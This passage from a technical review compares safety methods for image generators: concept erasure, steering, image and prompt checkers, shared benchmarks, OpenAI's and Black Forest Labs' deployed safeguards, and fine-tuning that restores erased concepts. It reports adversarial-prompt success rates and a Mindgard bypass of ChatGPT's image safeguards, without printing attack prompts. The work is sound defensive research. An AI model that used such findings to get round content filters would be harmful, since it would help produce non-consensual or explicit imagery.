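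ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ

Here ε is the predicted noise, and ᾱₜ is a known number that falls as the noise level rises. A small network called a probe gives this estimate an NSFW score. The correcting network receives the score and a summary of the current latent, remembers earlier steps, and chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. The corrected noise prediction is

ε̃ = ε_guided − 3 · a · d

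The correction d applies only where the prompt and a description of unsafe content push the latent in the same direction and the unsafe push is at least 0.05. Its size equals the smaller of the two pushes.

Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.10 without a prompt, 0.20 with the prompt and 0.18 with the unsafe description. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. The prompt's push is 0.10 and the unsafe description's is 0.08, so d is 0.08. At full strength, the correction subtracts 3d, which lowers the value to 0.85 − 0.24 = 0.61. Guidance multiplies the prompt's push by 7.5, and d can't exceed that push, so the correction never removes more than 3/7.5, or 40%, of what the prompt adds. This limit protects the requested scene but also restricts how much unsafe content the method can remove.

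The correcting network receives a reward whenever the NSFW score falls, minus a penalty for strong corrections and for moving the latent far from its original path. It receives a further reward for the finished picture's safety, attractiveness and prompt fit. The frequent rewards matter most for safety. Without them, 31% of pictures were inappropriate, compared with 19% or 21% for the full method (Han and Lee report both figures).

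Han and Lee trained the probe on scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, and used the same two detectors to evaluate the main results. The share of inappropriate pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 41% to 21% on I2P prompts from all seven categories, and from 49% to 17% on adversarial prompts. In an appendix, they repeated the test with Q16, which they never used in training, and the shares fell from 43% to 20% and from 51% to 18%, respectively. The improvement therefore isn't due only to using the same detectors for training and evaluation.

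About a fifth of the pictures are still inappropriate. SAFREE, an older method that needs no training, does nearly as well, with Q16 classifying 23% and 22% of its pictures as inappropriate. The training prompts also come from I2P, so the network may do worse on other kinds of prompts.

Han and Lee also tested attacks that interfere with the denoising. With the correction, 28% to 48% of the pictures were inappropriate, depending on when the attack began, compared with 60% to 72% for the unprotected model. The practical value of this result is doubtful, because anyone who can interfere with the denoising can probably switch off the correction too.

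### SafetyDPO learns from pairs of pictures

In preference-based training, the developer provides pairs of pictures and specifies which one in each pair the model should prefer, so no reward score is needed. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to safety. Its method was originally called SafetyDPO, and other researchers still use that name.

For 723 unsafe concepts in seven categories, a language model wrote prompts and then rewrote each one without the unsafe part. The image model drew a picture for both versions. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, using direct preference optimization (DPO):

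loss = −log σ(−β · [(e⁺ − e⁺_old) − (e⁻ − e⁻_old)])

Here e⁺ is the model's noise-prediction error on the safe picture, e⁻ is its error on the unsafe one, and "old" marks the frozen copy's errors. The constant β sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences, and σ is the sigmoid function.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both old errors are 0.20, and training lowers the error on the safe picture to 0.18 and raises the error on the unsafe one to 0.23. The model is now better at producing the safe picture and worse at producing the unsafe one. The bracket is −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05, and with β = 100 the loss falls to 0.007.

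Liu and colleagues apply this loss twice to each pair, once with the unsafe prompt to train the model to draw the safe picture instead, and once with the safe prompt so that the model keeps drawing what the user asked for.

They train one LoRA per category, because a single LoRA did worse as the number of concepts grew, and merge them. For each unit, the merged LoRA takes its weights from the category whose LoRA most often reacts most strongly to a sample of unsafe prompts. This assumes that different categories, such as violence and nudity, mostly depend on different units.

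SafetyDPO trains without a detector, which avoids reward exploitation, but it treats every picture from an unsafe prompt as unsafe. Liu and colleagues measured the probability that one of their prompts produces an inappropriate picture at only 0.43, so the model probably learns from many pairs to prefer one harmless picture to another.

Kumar and colleagues object that the pairs are also fixed in advance, so training can't respond to unsafe images that appear only as the model changes. Using NudeNet, they report 425 exposed body parts for SafetyDPO on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Vysotskyi and colleagues report 586 for the unmodified model, so the improvement looks small, although counts from different papers may not be comparable. Kumar and colleagues' Q16 result for SafetyDPO is less reliable, because the overall rate they give, 19.82%, is lower than the rate for every category they list and so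 can't be the average of those rates.

### Preference training for few-step models

Many developers now distil image models, training a faster copy that needs only two to eight denoising steps. Removing nudity from the original and distilling it again would take a lot of computation, since one distillation method takes 32 GPU hours and another takes 36 hours on 72 processors. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead train the fast copy itself to avoid nudity, which takes about 15 minutes on one processor.

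They argue that the DPO loss suits these models poorly. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise determines the error in the estimated picture:

‖x₀ − f(xₜ)‖² = ((1 − αₜ) / αₜ) · ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ)‖²

Here f(xₜ) is the model's estimate of the finished picture x₀ from the noisy version xₜ, and αₜ depends only on the noise level. Some few-step models blend this estimate with the noisy input, so the relation no longer holds and a lower noise error doesn't guarantee a better picture.

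Their method, CePU, measures how much the estimate changes between two neighbouring noise levels, t and s:

consistency error = ‖f(xₜ) − f(xₛ)‖²

A few-step model must produce nearly the same picture from any noise level, so this error should be small for pictures that the model generates well. CePU replaces the noise error in the DPO loss with this error. Training lowers it for the safe picture and raises it for the unsafe one, while another term preserves the model's predictions for harmless prompts. The derivation leaves out interactions between distant noise levels, and Patel and colleagues call the result a heuristic, so the method has to be justified by its test results.

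To make a pair, they add noise to an unsafe picture and denoise it with a safe prompt, which keeps the layout. No detector takes part in the training, and NudeNet grades the results. The table gives the total detections on several prompt sets, including adversarial ones. It also gives LPIPS, a measure of how much harmless pictures changed visibly, where lower is better:

| Model | DreamShaper, detections | DreamShaper, LPIPS | SD-Turbo, detections | SD-Turbo, LPIPS |
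|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| SafetyDPO | 217 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

Both methods used the same training pairs, so the comparison mainly tests the loss. SafetyDPO removed 93% and 98% of the detections, which hardly supports the claim that the older loss is ineffective on few-step models. CePU removed somewhat more and changed harmless pictures less, especially on SD-Turbo. The theory explains the SD-Turbo result less well, because that model's developers used a different kind of distillation.

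CePU's advantage over SafetyDPO is larger when the target is a particular person. After either method erased Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper, face-recognition software no longer found her in any test picture. But it still recognised other celebrities in 55% of their pictures after CePU and only 33% after SafetyDPO, compared with 68% before training.

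## Filters, erasure and retraining on shared tests

Results from different papers are hard to compare, so studies that run several safety measures on the same prompts and judge all the pictures the same way are more informative. Few of these studies include more than two kinds of measure, and the developers of one of the competing methods usually ran them.

### ForceForget and ten rivals

Han and Li compared ForceForget with ten methods that change the model's weights or steer generation. They used the official code for those methods and checked every picture with NudeNet. The table shows the clearest contrasts and gives the removal rate for the three sets of adversarial prompts (Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D).

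| Method | Exposed body parts, I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | P4D | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 810 | 0% | 0% | 36.76% | 31.33 | 19.59 |
| SafeGen | 405 | 81.75% | 98.90% | 91.18% | 30.85 | 22.61 |
| SLD (max) | 220 | 67.37% | 29.70% | 80.15% | 28.62 | 37.02 |
| ESD | 133 | 63.51% | 96.30% | 83.46% | 29.89 | 23.63 |
| MACE | 117 | 73.10% | 99.90% | 97.79% | 28.85 | 24.00 |
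| RECE | 92 | 95.44% | 73.10% | 86.03% | 30.49 | 22.12 |
| DuMo | 45 | 99.65% | 96.40% | 97.79% | 30.59 | 28.96 |
| ForceForget | 38 | 100% | 100% | 99.63% | 30.53 | 26.73 |

DuMo, a method from 2025, alters the details that the U-Net passes directly from its shrinking stage to its enlarging stage.

ForceForget removed the most nudity of the eleven methods, but its picture quality was average. Four methods had a better FID and five had a better CLIP score. RECE had the best FID but let nudity through in 27% of pictures from the MMA prompts. SLD at its strongest setting had the worst FID and failed on 70% of the same prompts.

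Resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. RECE did well on Ring-A-Bell and poorly on MMA, while MACE did the opposite. A paper that tested only one of these sets could have presented either method as more robust, depending on which it chose.

The comparison on I2P also depends on which body parts are counted. ESD has far fewer total detections than SLD (133 against 220), but slightly more when feet, bellies and armpits are excluded (65 against 59). ForceForget still has the fewest with these excluded, at 10, compared with 19 for DuMo.

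Han and Li got the perfect scores on adversarial prompts that the attacks' developers had already published, so nobody had designed them to defeat ForceForget. An attack that adapts to ForceForget's own weights might do much better. The paper's text also claims 100% on P4D, but its table gives 99.63%, which means NudeNet flagged one of the 272 pictures.

Han and Li also tested whether the models could still draw what they should. ForceForget drew recognisable celebrities in 90.7% of cases, the second-best result. In another test, a vision-language model judged whether pictures from I2P's sexual prompts were safe and fitted the prompt. Co-Erasing, which trains the model with both text and pictures, did worst with 44.1%, although it left only 53 exposed body parts on I2P. It evidently removes much of the harmless content along with the nudity.

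DuMo's results were different with Q16, the broader detector of inappropriate images. Q16 flagged 33.1% of DuMo's images from the sexual prompts, only slightly less than the unmodified model's 35.6%. MACE had the lowest rate at 12.5%, followed by ForceForget at 13.2%. ForceForget had an advantage in this test because Han and Li had trained this version against violence as well as nudity. DuMo's result suggests that it removes exposed body parts but leaves other content that Q16 flags.

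### Editing an existing picture

The largest differences appeared when the models edited an existing picture. Han and Li ran nearly the same test as the ShieldDiff paper, giving each model 800 nude pictures to edit, and repeated it with a picture that contained no nudity. The table gives the share of results in which NudeNet found none:

| Method | Nude input | Input without nudity |
|---|---|---|
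| ForceForget | 96.4% | 100% |
| RECE | 28.6% | 60.6% |
| SafeGen | 18.8% | 59.2% |
| ESD | 12.4% | 87.2% |
| Co-Erasing | 9.75% | 93.8% |
| MACE | 8.4% | 91.0% |

MACE did well on prompts alone but failed on more than 90% of nude input images. This makes sense because MACE mainly changes how the model responds to words, and most of the nudity here comes from the image. ForceForget's result is harder to explain because ForceForget also edits the layers that take in the prompt.

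ForceForget may change the input picture more than the other methods do. The removal rate doesn't measure whether the result still resembles the input, so a model could score well by drawing a different person in clothes. That would still prevent a nude picture, but it would make the model less useful for ordinary editing. Comparing each method's results with the inputs would show whether ForceForget changes them more.

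The test without nudity is relevant to fake nudes of real people, but it used only one input picture. Its 100% rate therefore doesn't show how the model would handle photographs with other poses, clothes or lighting. Han and Li also left out five of the ten competing methods, including SLD and DuMo, because those methods' software didn't work with the editing program.

### How Espresso decides

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) compared a new image checker with seven methods that change the diffusion model's weights. It appeared at the security conference CODASPY in 2025.

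Stable Diffusion's own checker compares a picture's CLIP vector only with unwanted concepts, while Espresso also compares it with an acceptable alternative. For nudity, the alternative is "clean". If s_u is the cosine similarity to the unwanted concept and s_a the similarity to the acceptable one, the probability that the picture is unacceptable is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (s_u − s_a)))

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.26 to "nudity" and 0.23 to "clean". The difference of 0.03 gives a 95% probability of "nudity", so Espresso replaces the picture. It would also replace a picture with similarities of 0.20 and 0.17, which a checker with a fixed threshold of 0.22 for "nudity" would let through. Lowering both similarities by the same amount therefore doesn't help an attacker evade Espresso.

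The choice of alternative affects what Espresso blocks. Das and colleagues rejected "clothed" because Espresso then blocked acceptable pictures with little exposed skin.

They also trained Espresso's copy of CLIP further, with ten unacceptable and ten acceptable prompts and one picture for each. For opposites such as nudity and "clean", the training loss is

loss = L(a, a) + L(u, u) − L(u, a) − L(a, u) − D

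Here L(u, a) is CLIP's usual loss for matching unacceptable pictures with acceptable prompts, and the other terms follow the same pattern. D is the squared distance between the vectors of the two kinds of prompt. Minimising the loss pulls each picture towards its own kind of prompt and pushes the two kinds apart. After this training, adversarial pictures were further on the "nudity" side of the boundary, and the average gap in similarity rose from 10.28 to 16.82 on the paper's scale.

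### Espresso's results

Das and colleagues graded the pictures with an untrained copy of CLIP, which estimated how likely each one was to show nudity rather than something "clean". Lower is better in the first two columns. The last column shows how well pictures still matched ordinary captions, where 1 means no loss. CCE is the strongest attack in the comparison, and the researchers adapted it to Espresso.

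| Method | Nudity, I2P prompts | Nudity, CCE attack | Match with ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation (CA) | 82% | 100% | 0.93 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 83% | 100% | 0.79 |
| SA | 69% | 98% | 0.79 |
| ESD | 62% | 92% | 0.82 |
| UCE | 70% | 100% | 0.96 |
| SDD | 57% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Moderator | 87% | 99% | 0.93 |
| Espresso | 15% | 0% | 0.94 |

Forget-Me-Not weakens the model's attention to the unwanted concept. SDD trains the model to treat the concept like an empty prompt, and Moderator subtracts the weight changes that encode the concept.

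The grading method favours Espresso. Espresso blocks pictures that its own version of CLIP places closer to "nudity" than to "clean", and another copy of CLIP then grades the remaining pictures by the same comparison. A nude picture that CLIP misclassifies could therefore pass both the filter and the grading. NudeNet or human reviewers would have provided a more independent check.

The printed formula for this grade is also incomplete. Without the factor of 100, it can only give results between about 12% and 88%, yet the paper reports values of 0% and 100%. The researchers probably scaled the similarities or counted pictures. The percentages are useful for comparing methods within this test, but they aren't the share of pictures that show nudity.

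Espresso matched ordinary captions much less well for some other concepts, scoring 0.59 for violence and 0.37 for both Nemo and Captain Marvel. Das and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous names, since Nemo is both a fish and a ship's captain. Changing the concept to "Nemo fish" raised the score to 0.97 on their validation data.

A low score here probably reflects changes in Espresso's own CLIP, which users never see, rather than worse pictures for users. With the violence setting, Espresso blocked only 8% of ordinary pictures, which could lower the average match by about 8% but not by 41%. The false positive rate better measures how a checker affects users' ordinary pictures.

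Das and colleagues report that rate in a comparison with an image checker from *Unsafe Diffusion*, which trained a separate classifier for each type of unsafe content:

| Content | Missed by older checker | Missed by Espresso | Wrongly blocked by older checker | Wrongly blocked by Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 1% | 1% |
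| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 1% | 6% |

Espresso missed far less nudity without blocking more ordinary pictures. But the test for wrongly blocked pictures used only 200 everyday captions, so 1% means about two pictures, and the true rate could be between 0.1% and 3.6%. The test also provides little evidence about harder cases such as swimwear or classical art.

Adversarial prompts from SneakyPrompt, an attack designed to evade filters, were more successful. Espresso missed 40% of the nudity and 70% of the disturbing content they produced, while the older checker missed 67% and 82%, respectively. Espresso missed at most 16% of the nudity produced by the other four attacks, so its robustness depends heavily on the kind of attack.

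Das and colleagues also derived a mathematical guarantee. If x is the picture's vector, g the estimated probability that it is unacceptable and Γ the limit for blocking it, no change δ to the vector can reverse the decision to block as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ (1 − 100 / (100 + 2 · |g − Γ|)) · ‖x‖

With a limit of 50% and a picture that Espresso classifies with complete confidence, the guarantee covers only changes of up to about 1% of the vector's length. It assumes an attacker who can change the vector directly, who is harder to defend against than one who can only type a prompt. The guarantee is too narrow to explain Espresso's good results, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

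### The 2025 benchmark of erasure methods

A benchmark from East China Normal University and Alibaba has the advantage that its researchers weren't promoting a method of their own. Chen, Li and colleagues published it in February 2025 as *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, and Chen and colleagues revised it in May under another title.

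For the main test in May, the researchers tried to remove nudity, violence and horror together, using a list of 14 keywords. They calculated the share of unsafe pictures each method eliminated on their four sets of prompts. In a separate test, they used 150 adversarial prompts for nudity on models they had edited to remove only nudity. The FID scores in the table come from the February version.

| Method | Unsafe pictures eliminated | Nude pictures eliminated, adversarial prompts | FID, COCO |
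|---|---|---|---|
| SLD (max) | 91.8% | 93.9% | 33.43 |
| SLD (strong) | 80.2% | 51.5% | 27.72 |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 6.0% | 26.32 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 92.1% | 22.24 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 73.7% | 24.70 |
| SLD (medium) | 58.4% | 3.0% | 24.02 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 91.9% | 51.24 |
| UCE | 26.1% | 49.5% | 33.67 |
| ESD-x | 7.9% | 10.9% | 18.64 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 44.3% | 17.77 |

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a description of unwanted content. Like SLD, it steers the image during generation and needs no training.

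On the ordinary prompts, steering often removed more unsafe content than changing the weights. The exceptions were AdvUnlearn and SalUn, which did better than medium-strength SLD. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training methods did poorly because each concept needs its own settings. The benchmark used one configuration for a broad mixture of subjects, so the result applies mainly to developers who want to remove many subjects at once with little tuning. It doesn't show that ESD is nearly useless when it only has to remove nudity, as in Han and Li's version.

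The adversarial prompts removed most of steering's advantage, except at SLD's strongest setting. The negative prompt fell from 71.7% to 6.0%, and medium SLD from 58.4% to 3.0%. Chen and colleagues call AdvUnlearn the most robust method, but the strongest SLD setting did slightly better on all three subjects in their table. That setting had a much worse FID, however, so an operator might still prefer AdvUnlearn.

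Chen and colleagues also compared how much each method removed nudity with how much it removed feet, armpits and bellies. Medium SLD was the most selective, with a gap of 12 percentage points, followed by ESD-x and AdvUnlearn with about 10. SalUn removed a larger share of the harmless body parts than of the sexual ones, by about 6 points, which supports the suspicion that SalUn damages the model's general ability to draw people.

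The choice of keywords also had a large effect. In February, the researchers repeated the test with 20 keywords from SLD's developers, which cover topics such as theft and drug use. The share of unsafe pictures eliminated fell from 90% to 63% for SLD's strongest setting and from 30% to below zero for UCE. The prompts and classifier were the same, so much of a method's apparent strength comes from the keywords used to describe the unwanted content.

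### What changed between February and May

The February version covered five subjects, including hateful and political content, while the May version covers three. The main finding is the same in both. The strongest SLD setting eliminated 90% of unsafe pictures in February and 91.8% in May, while ESD-u eliminated 12% in February and 5.4% in May.

SalUn and SelfD, which learns a safer direction inside the model, switched order between February and May. SalUn went from 52% to 64%, and SelfD from 64% to 55.5%. Someone may have swapped two columns, so small differences between these methods aren't reliable.

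Some picture-quality scores are the same in both versions, including an FID of 17.77 for ESD-u and 51.24 for MACE. Editing the models again for the narrower list of subjects should have changed at least some of these scores, so the researchers either reused the February models or copied the old scores. If they copied the scores, the May version pairs each method's safety result with the quality of a different edited model.

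### Why the rankings disagree

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also compared an image checker, a model trained on filtered data, steering and weight changes on the same prompts. The paper's own method checks the prompt's vector against groups of safe and unsafe examples. If the prompt seems unsafe, the software still generates the picture, but it finds the regions most closely linked to the unsafe content and blurs them.

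The next table shows how much unsafe content each method removed on I2P, compared with the unmodified model. Han and Li and Zhang and colleagues counted body parts, while Chen and colleagues counted unsafe pictures of any kind.

| Method | Han and Li | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 86% | – | 33% |
| ESD | 84% | 64% | 6% (ESD-u) |
| SLD (max) | 73% | 83% | 92% |
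| SafeGen | 50% | 93% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 40% | 48% | – |
| Image checker | – | 75% | – |

ESD does better than SLD in one study and worse in the other two. SafeGen is the weakest erasure method in Han and Li's results, but in *Disciplined Diffusion* only the paper's own method, which scores 97%, does better.

Some of these differences have plausible explanations. *Disciplined Diffusion* may have used ESD-x rather than ESD-u. Its 64% is close to the 58% implied by *RealEra*'s counts for ESD-x, while Han and Li's 84% fits ESD-u. *Disciplined Diffusion* also used only I2P's sexual prompts, which may favour SafeGen because that method works best on very explicit images. But Han and colleagues found SafeGen weak on the sexual prompts too, so the choice of prompts can't fully explain the difference.

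The image checker's result is just as uncertain. The checker removed more nudity than ESD in *Disciplined Diffusion*, but far less in the ShieldDiff paper. A single shared test removes many sources of error, but the ranking still depends on the version of each method, the target and the detector.

### Prompt checkers beside an erased model

*Seeing It Before It Happens* tested prompt checkers, ESD and SLD on the same I2P prompts. It also introduced IGD, a small classifier that uses the denoiser's predicted noise at step 5 of 50. IGD can stop the generation of an unsafe image before most of the denoising steps have run.

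If each filter were set to catch 95% of the sexual prompts, IGD would refuse 26% of harmless captions, GuardT2I 36%, OpenAI's moderation service 44% and Latent Guard 76%.

IGD's lead may have little to do with recognising unsafe content. The researchers trained it to distinguish I2P prompts from COCO captions, then tested it on other examples from the same two sources. It flagged about 90% of the ordinary I2P prompts, but in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, people found unsafe content in only 41% of the pictures generated from I2P prompts. IGD probably learned to recognise the style of I2P prompts, which often describe elaborate artwork, while COCO captions describe everyday photographs.

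The results for ESD and SLD have a different problem, as they seem to be mislabeled. The study reports that ESD produced nudity for 76% of sexual prompts, 97% of violent prompts and 99% of prompts about illegal activity. These can't be failure rates, because the unmodified model produces nudity for only about 16% of I2P prompts. They make more sense as the share of images without nudity, which would mean that ESD succeeded on 76% of sexual prompts, strong SLD on 58% and weak SLD on 42%, in the expected order.

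Even with that correction, the test can't show whether a prompt checker works better than erasure, because the researchers graded the checkers on whether they recognised a prompt's source but graded ESD and SLD on whether the picture showed nudity.

### DiffGuard and ShieldDiff

None of the studies described so far tested DiffGuard and ShieldDiff on the same prompts, or included a prompt checker, an erased model and a reward-trained model in one test. ForceForget's comparison has no prompt checker, and *Seeing It Before It Happens* has no reward-trained model. Han and Li also left ShieldDiff out of their comparison, although both had worked on it.

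Still, the separate tests let us roughly compare ShieldDiff and ForceForget. Both papers used NudeNet and I2P's sexual prompts. ShieldDiff removed 97.8% and ForceForget 97.96%, a difference of one or two pictures in 931. Each method had an FID about three points worse than ESD's in its own paper, so they look about equal on text prompts. ForceForget was probably much better on edits of nude pictures, because ShieldDiff's nudity score in a nearly identical test was only 17% below ESD's, and ESD rarely succeeded.

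The SneakyPrompt results for DiffGuard and ShieldDiff measure different things, although the figures are similar. DiffGuard accepted 3.8% of the unsafe prompts in an existing set based on SneakyPrompt, and some of those it accepted might have produced harmless pictures. For ShieldDiff, the attack program was run against ShieldDiff itself, and 3.3% of the resulting pictures showed nudity.

A fair test would generate several pictures for each prompt with the unmodified model, with DiffGuard in front of it, and with ShieldDiff. The share of prompts that lead to a nude picture would then be comparable:

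with DiffGuard: share accepted × share of accepted prompts that produce nudity

with ShieldDiff: share of all prompts that produce nudity

If DiffGuard accepted 4% of unsafe prompts and half of those prompts produced nudity, the combined failure rate would be 2%. A shared test would also need harmless prompts, including requests for swimwear and classical art, to compare DiffGuard's refusals with ShieldDiff's changes to ordinary pictures.

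An operator could also use both DiffGuard and ShieldDiff. Suppose that on the same prompts DiffGuard accepted 4% and ShieldDiff produced nudity for 3%. If their failures were unrelated, 0.12% of prompts would get past both, but the rate would be 3% if every prompt that defeated ShieldDiff also got past DiffGuard. Their failures probably overlap only partly, because DiffGuard checks the wording of prompts and ShieldDiff was trained using judgments of pictures, but nobody has measured how much. Whatever the overlap, users would get both DiffGuard's wrong refusals and ShieldDiff's altered pictures.

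*OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes that people with the code and weights can remove filters and steering, so the measured rates for DiffGuard, Espresso and SLD apply only where the operator controls the software.

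## What suits a hosted service and what suits a downloadable model

The right measure depends heavily on who controls the computer that runs the model. People who download a model can run it without a separate safety checker, but users of a hosted service can't remove the checker. A change to the weights comes with every copy of the model, though the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

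### What an operator can change after launch

The operator of a hosted service can add a word to a keyword list or change a checker's threshold, and the new rule can apply to every user the same day. The operator can also log refused prompts and have people review them to find where the checker goes wrong. These changes leave the model intact, so a bad rule can be reversed by deleting it. The operator can also set different rules for adults and children, whereas erasing a concept from the model removes it for every user.

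OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes several checks. A language model first reads the request and can refuse it. A second model, which can interpret both text and pictures, checks everything the user enters or uploads, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt. This matters for editing because the same short instruction can be harmless for one photograph and abusive for another.

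OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures. For sexual content, the results were:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

OpenAI reports that the differences in the last column aren't statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with four, two and one unsafe pictures from a set of only 193 prompts.

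According to the other two columns, the service blocked almost nine in ten sexual prompts. Across all categories, it blocked only 21.9% of prompts, and Sunburst drew a safe picture for 77.0%. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on its checkers to stop sexual content. If it released the model without them, most of this protection would probably disappear.

The card doesn't report how often the checks refuse harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's services, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 4 million harmless requests refused. Images 2.6 came out in November and has its own system card, so the rates for version 2.5 may no longer describe the current service.

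OpenAI's image models may not be diffusion models. In an addendum on the first version, OpenAI (2025) described it as autoregressive, meaning it generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. The checkers work with either kind of model because they examine prompts and finished pictures, but methods that edit a denoiser need a diffusion model.

An outside test suggests that Google handles risky prompts differently from some competitors. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* reports safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a benchmark that covers several kinds of harmful content. Nano Banana Pro tends to change a risky prompt so that it produces a safer picture, while Seedream either blocks the request or lets the harmful content through. Both models did especially badly on violent and disturbing content, so the overall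 rates are poor evidence of how well they prevent nudity.

### A failure and its repair

*OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), by the British AI security company Mindgard, reports that ChatGPT could produce sexualised pictures of fictitious and real people when OpenAI's safeguards were bypassed. Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January and published a notice three weeks later.

In June, the BBC reported that Mindgard had got sexualised and graphically violent images from ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). This may or may not have been the same weakness. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, described the instruction as completely innocent in itself. If it was, a prompt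 checker had little to detect, and the check on the finished picture should have stopped the result but didn't.

OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of request, but the researchers then found other ways around them. The safeguards still had some value because they applied to every user of the service, including people who knew of the original weakness. With a downloadable model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but people could have kept using the old one.

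A safeguard can also follow its rule and still allow an edit that many people would consider a violation. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the *Guardian* asked several chatbots to edit an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab but refused to remove a woman's dress. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, but did so after the request was reworded.

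NudeNet wouldn't flag a picture edited to uncover a person's hair, since uncovered hair isn't nudity. Concept erasure can't solve this either, because a model has to be able to draw hair. The harm comes from changing a particular person's picture, so a checker would have to compare the picture before and after the edit. A hosted service could add such a check for all its users.

### What comes with a download

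Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, combines several measures for its open-weight releases. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the company filtered nude and pornographic material out of the training data for FLUX.2. The company then used several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress unwanted concepts, both for text prompts and for edits of uploaded pictures. This is concept erasure in a commercial product, although the company doesn't say which method it used.

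The company had an outside firm, Cinder, test the models before release with about 3,800 prompts. The prompts covered intimate pictures of real people made without their consent and sexual images of children, two of the most serious kinds of misuse. People classified the results. Fine-tuning reduced the number of failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models.

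These are large improvements, but the company published failure rates only relative to the worst model in the test, HunyuanImage 3.0, so a rate ten times lower could mean 5% instead of 50%, or 0.5% instead of 5%. The company also chose the tests and paid for them.

*InGuard* gives absolute rates for ordinary pornography, from a test in which another AI model judged the pictures. The models ran without any guardrail:

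| Model | *InGuard*'s pornographic prompts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein base 9B | 30.5% | 52.8% | 1.2% |
| InternVL-U | 47.1% | 44.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51.7% | 44.8% | 2.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 64.1% | 50.0% | 11.2% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 76.9% | 60.3% | 25.5% |

The FLUX model produced the least pornography on two of the three sets, but the second most on Ring-A-Bell. The adversarial prompts in that set were tuned against old versions of Stable Diffusion, not FLUX. The results don't contradict Cinder's, which concern other content. They show that a model with filtered data and several rounds of safety training can still draw pornography for almost a third of ordinary explicit prompts, so a business that offers such a model to the public still needs checkers.

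Black Forest Labs supplies prompt and image filters with the model weights. The licence on the *FLUX.2 dev* model card requires users to run filters or review results manually, and the company may check known deployers at random. These terms give an identifiable business good reason to keep the filters, but they have little effect on someone who runs the model anonymously on their own graphics card.

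The smallest models in the family, FLUX.2 klein 4B and its base version, are released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* only recommends that users add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. Black Forest Labs expects people to run the klein models on their own computers more often than the other models in the family. It also reports that the klein models had the fewest failures in Cinder's test. This matters because the weights may be the only safeguard on a private computer.

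Black Forest Labs looks for misuse after release and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses, but it acknowledges that nobody can fully withdraw a model once people have copies. FLUX.2's successor, FLUX 3, reached the EU market in July 2026, according to the company's summary of the model's training data (Black Forest Labs, 2026). People can still use FLUX.2, just as researchers still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 four years after its release.

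### How long a change to the weights lasts

Further training can restore concepts that erasure has removed. Black Forest Labs' evaluation didn't measure how well FLUX.2 resists this. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing needed to do it, which is plausible but untested.

Kim and Qi describe IMMA, a 2023 method that changes a model's weights in advance to make unauthorised fine-tuning less effective. AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E. instead make the model more resistant to adversarial prompts, but a model that resists every known prompt can still be easy to retrain.

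No such defence is likely to last forever, since a person with enough pictures and computing power can teach a model almost anything. A useful test would compare how many pictures and how much computing power it takes to restore an erased concept with what it takes to teach the concept to a model that never learned it. If restoring it takes much less, the erasure has mostly hidden the concept. Filtering the training data should do better on this test, because it leaves less of the concept to recover.

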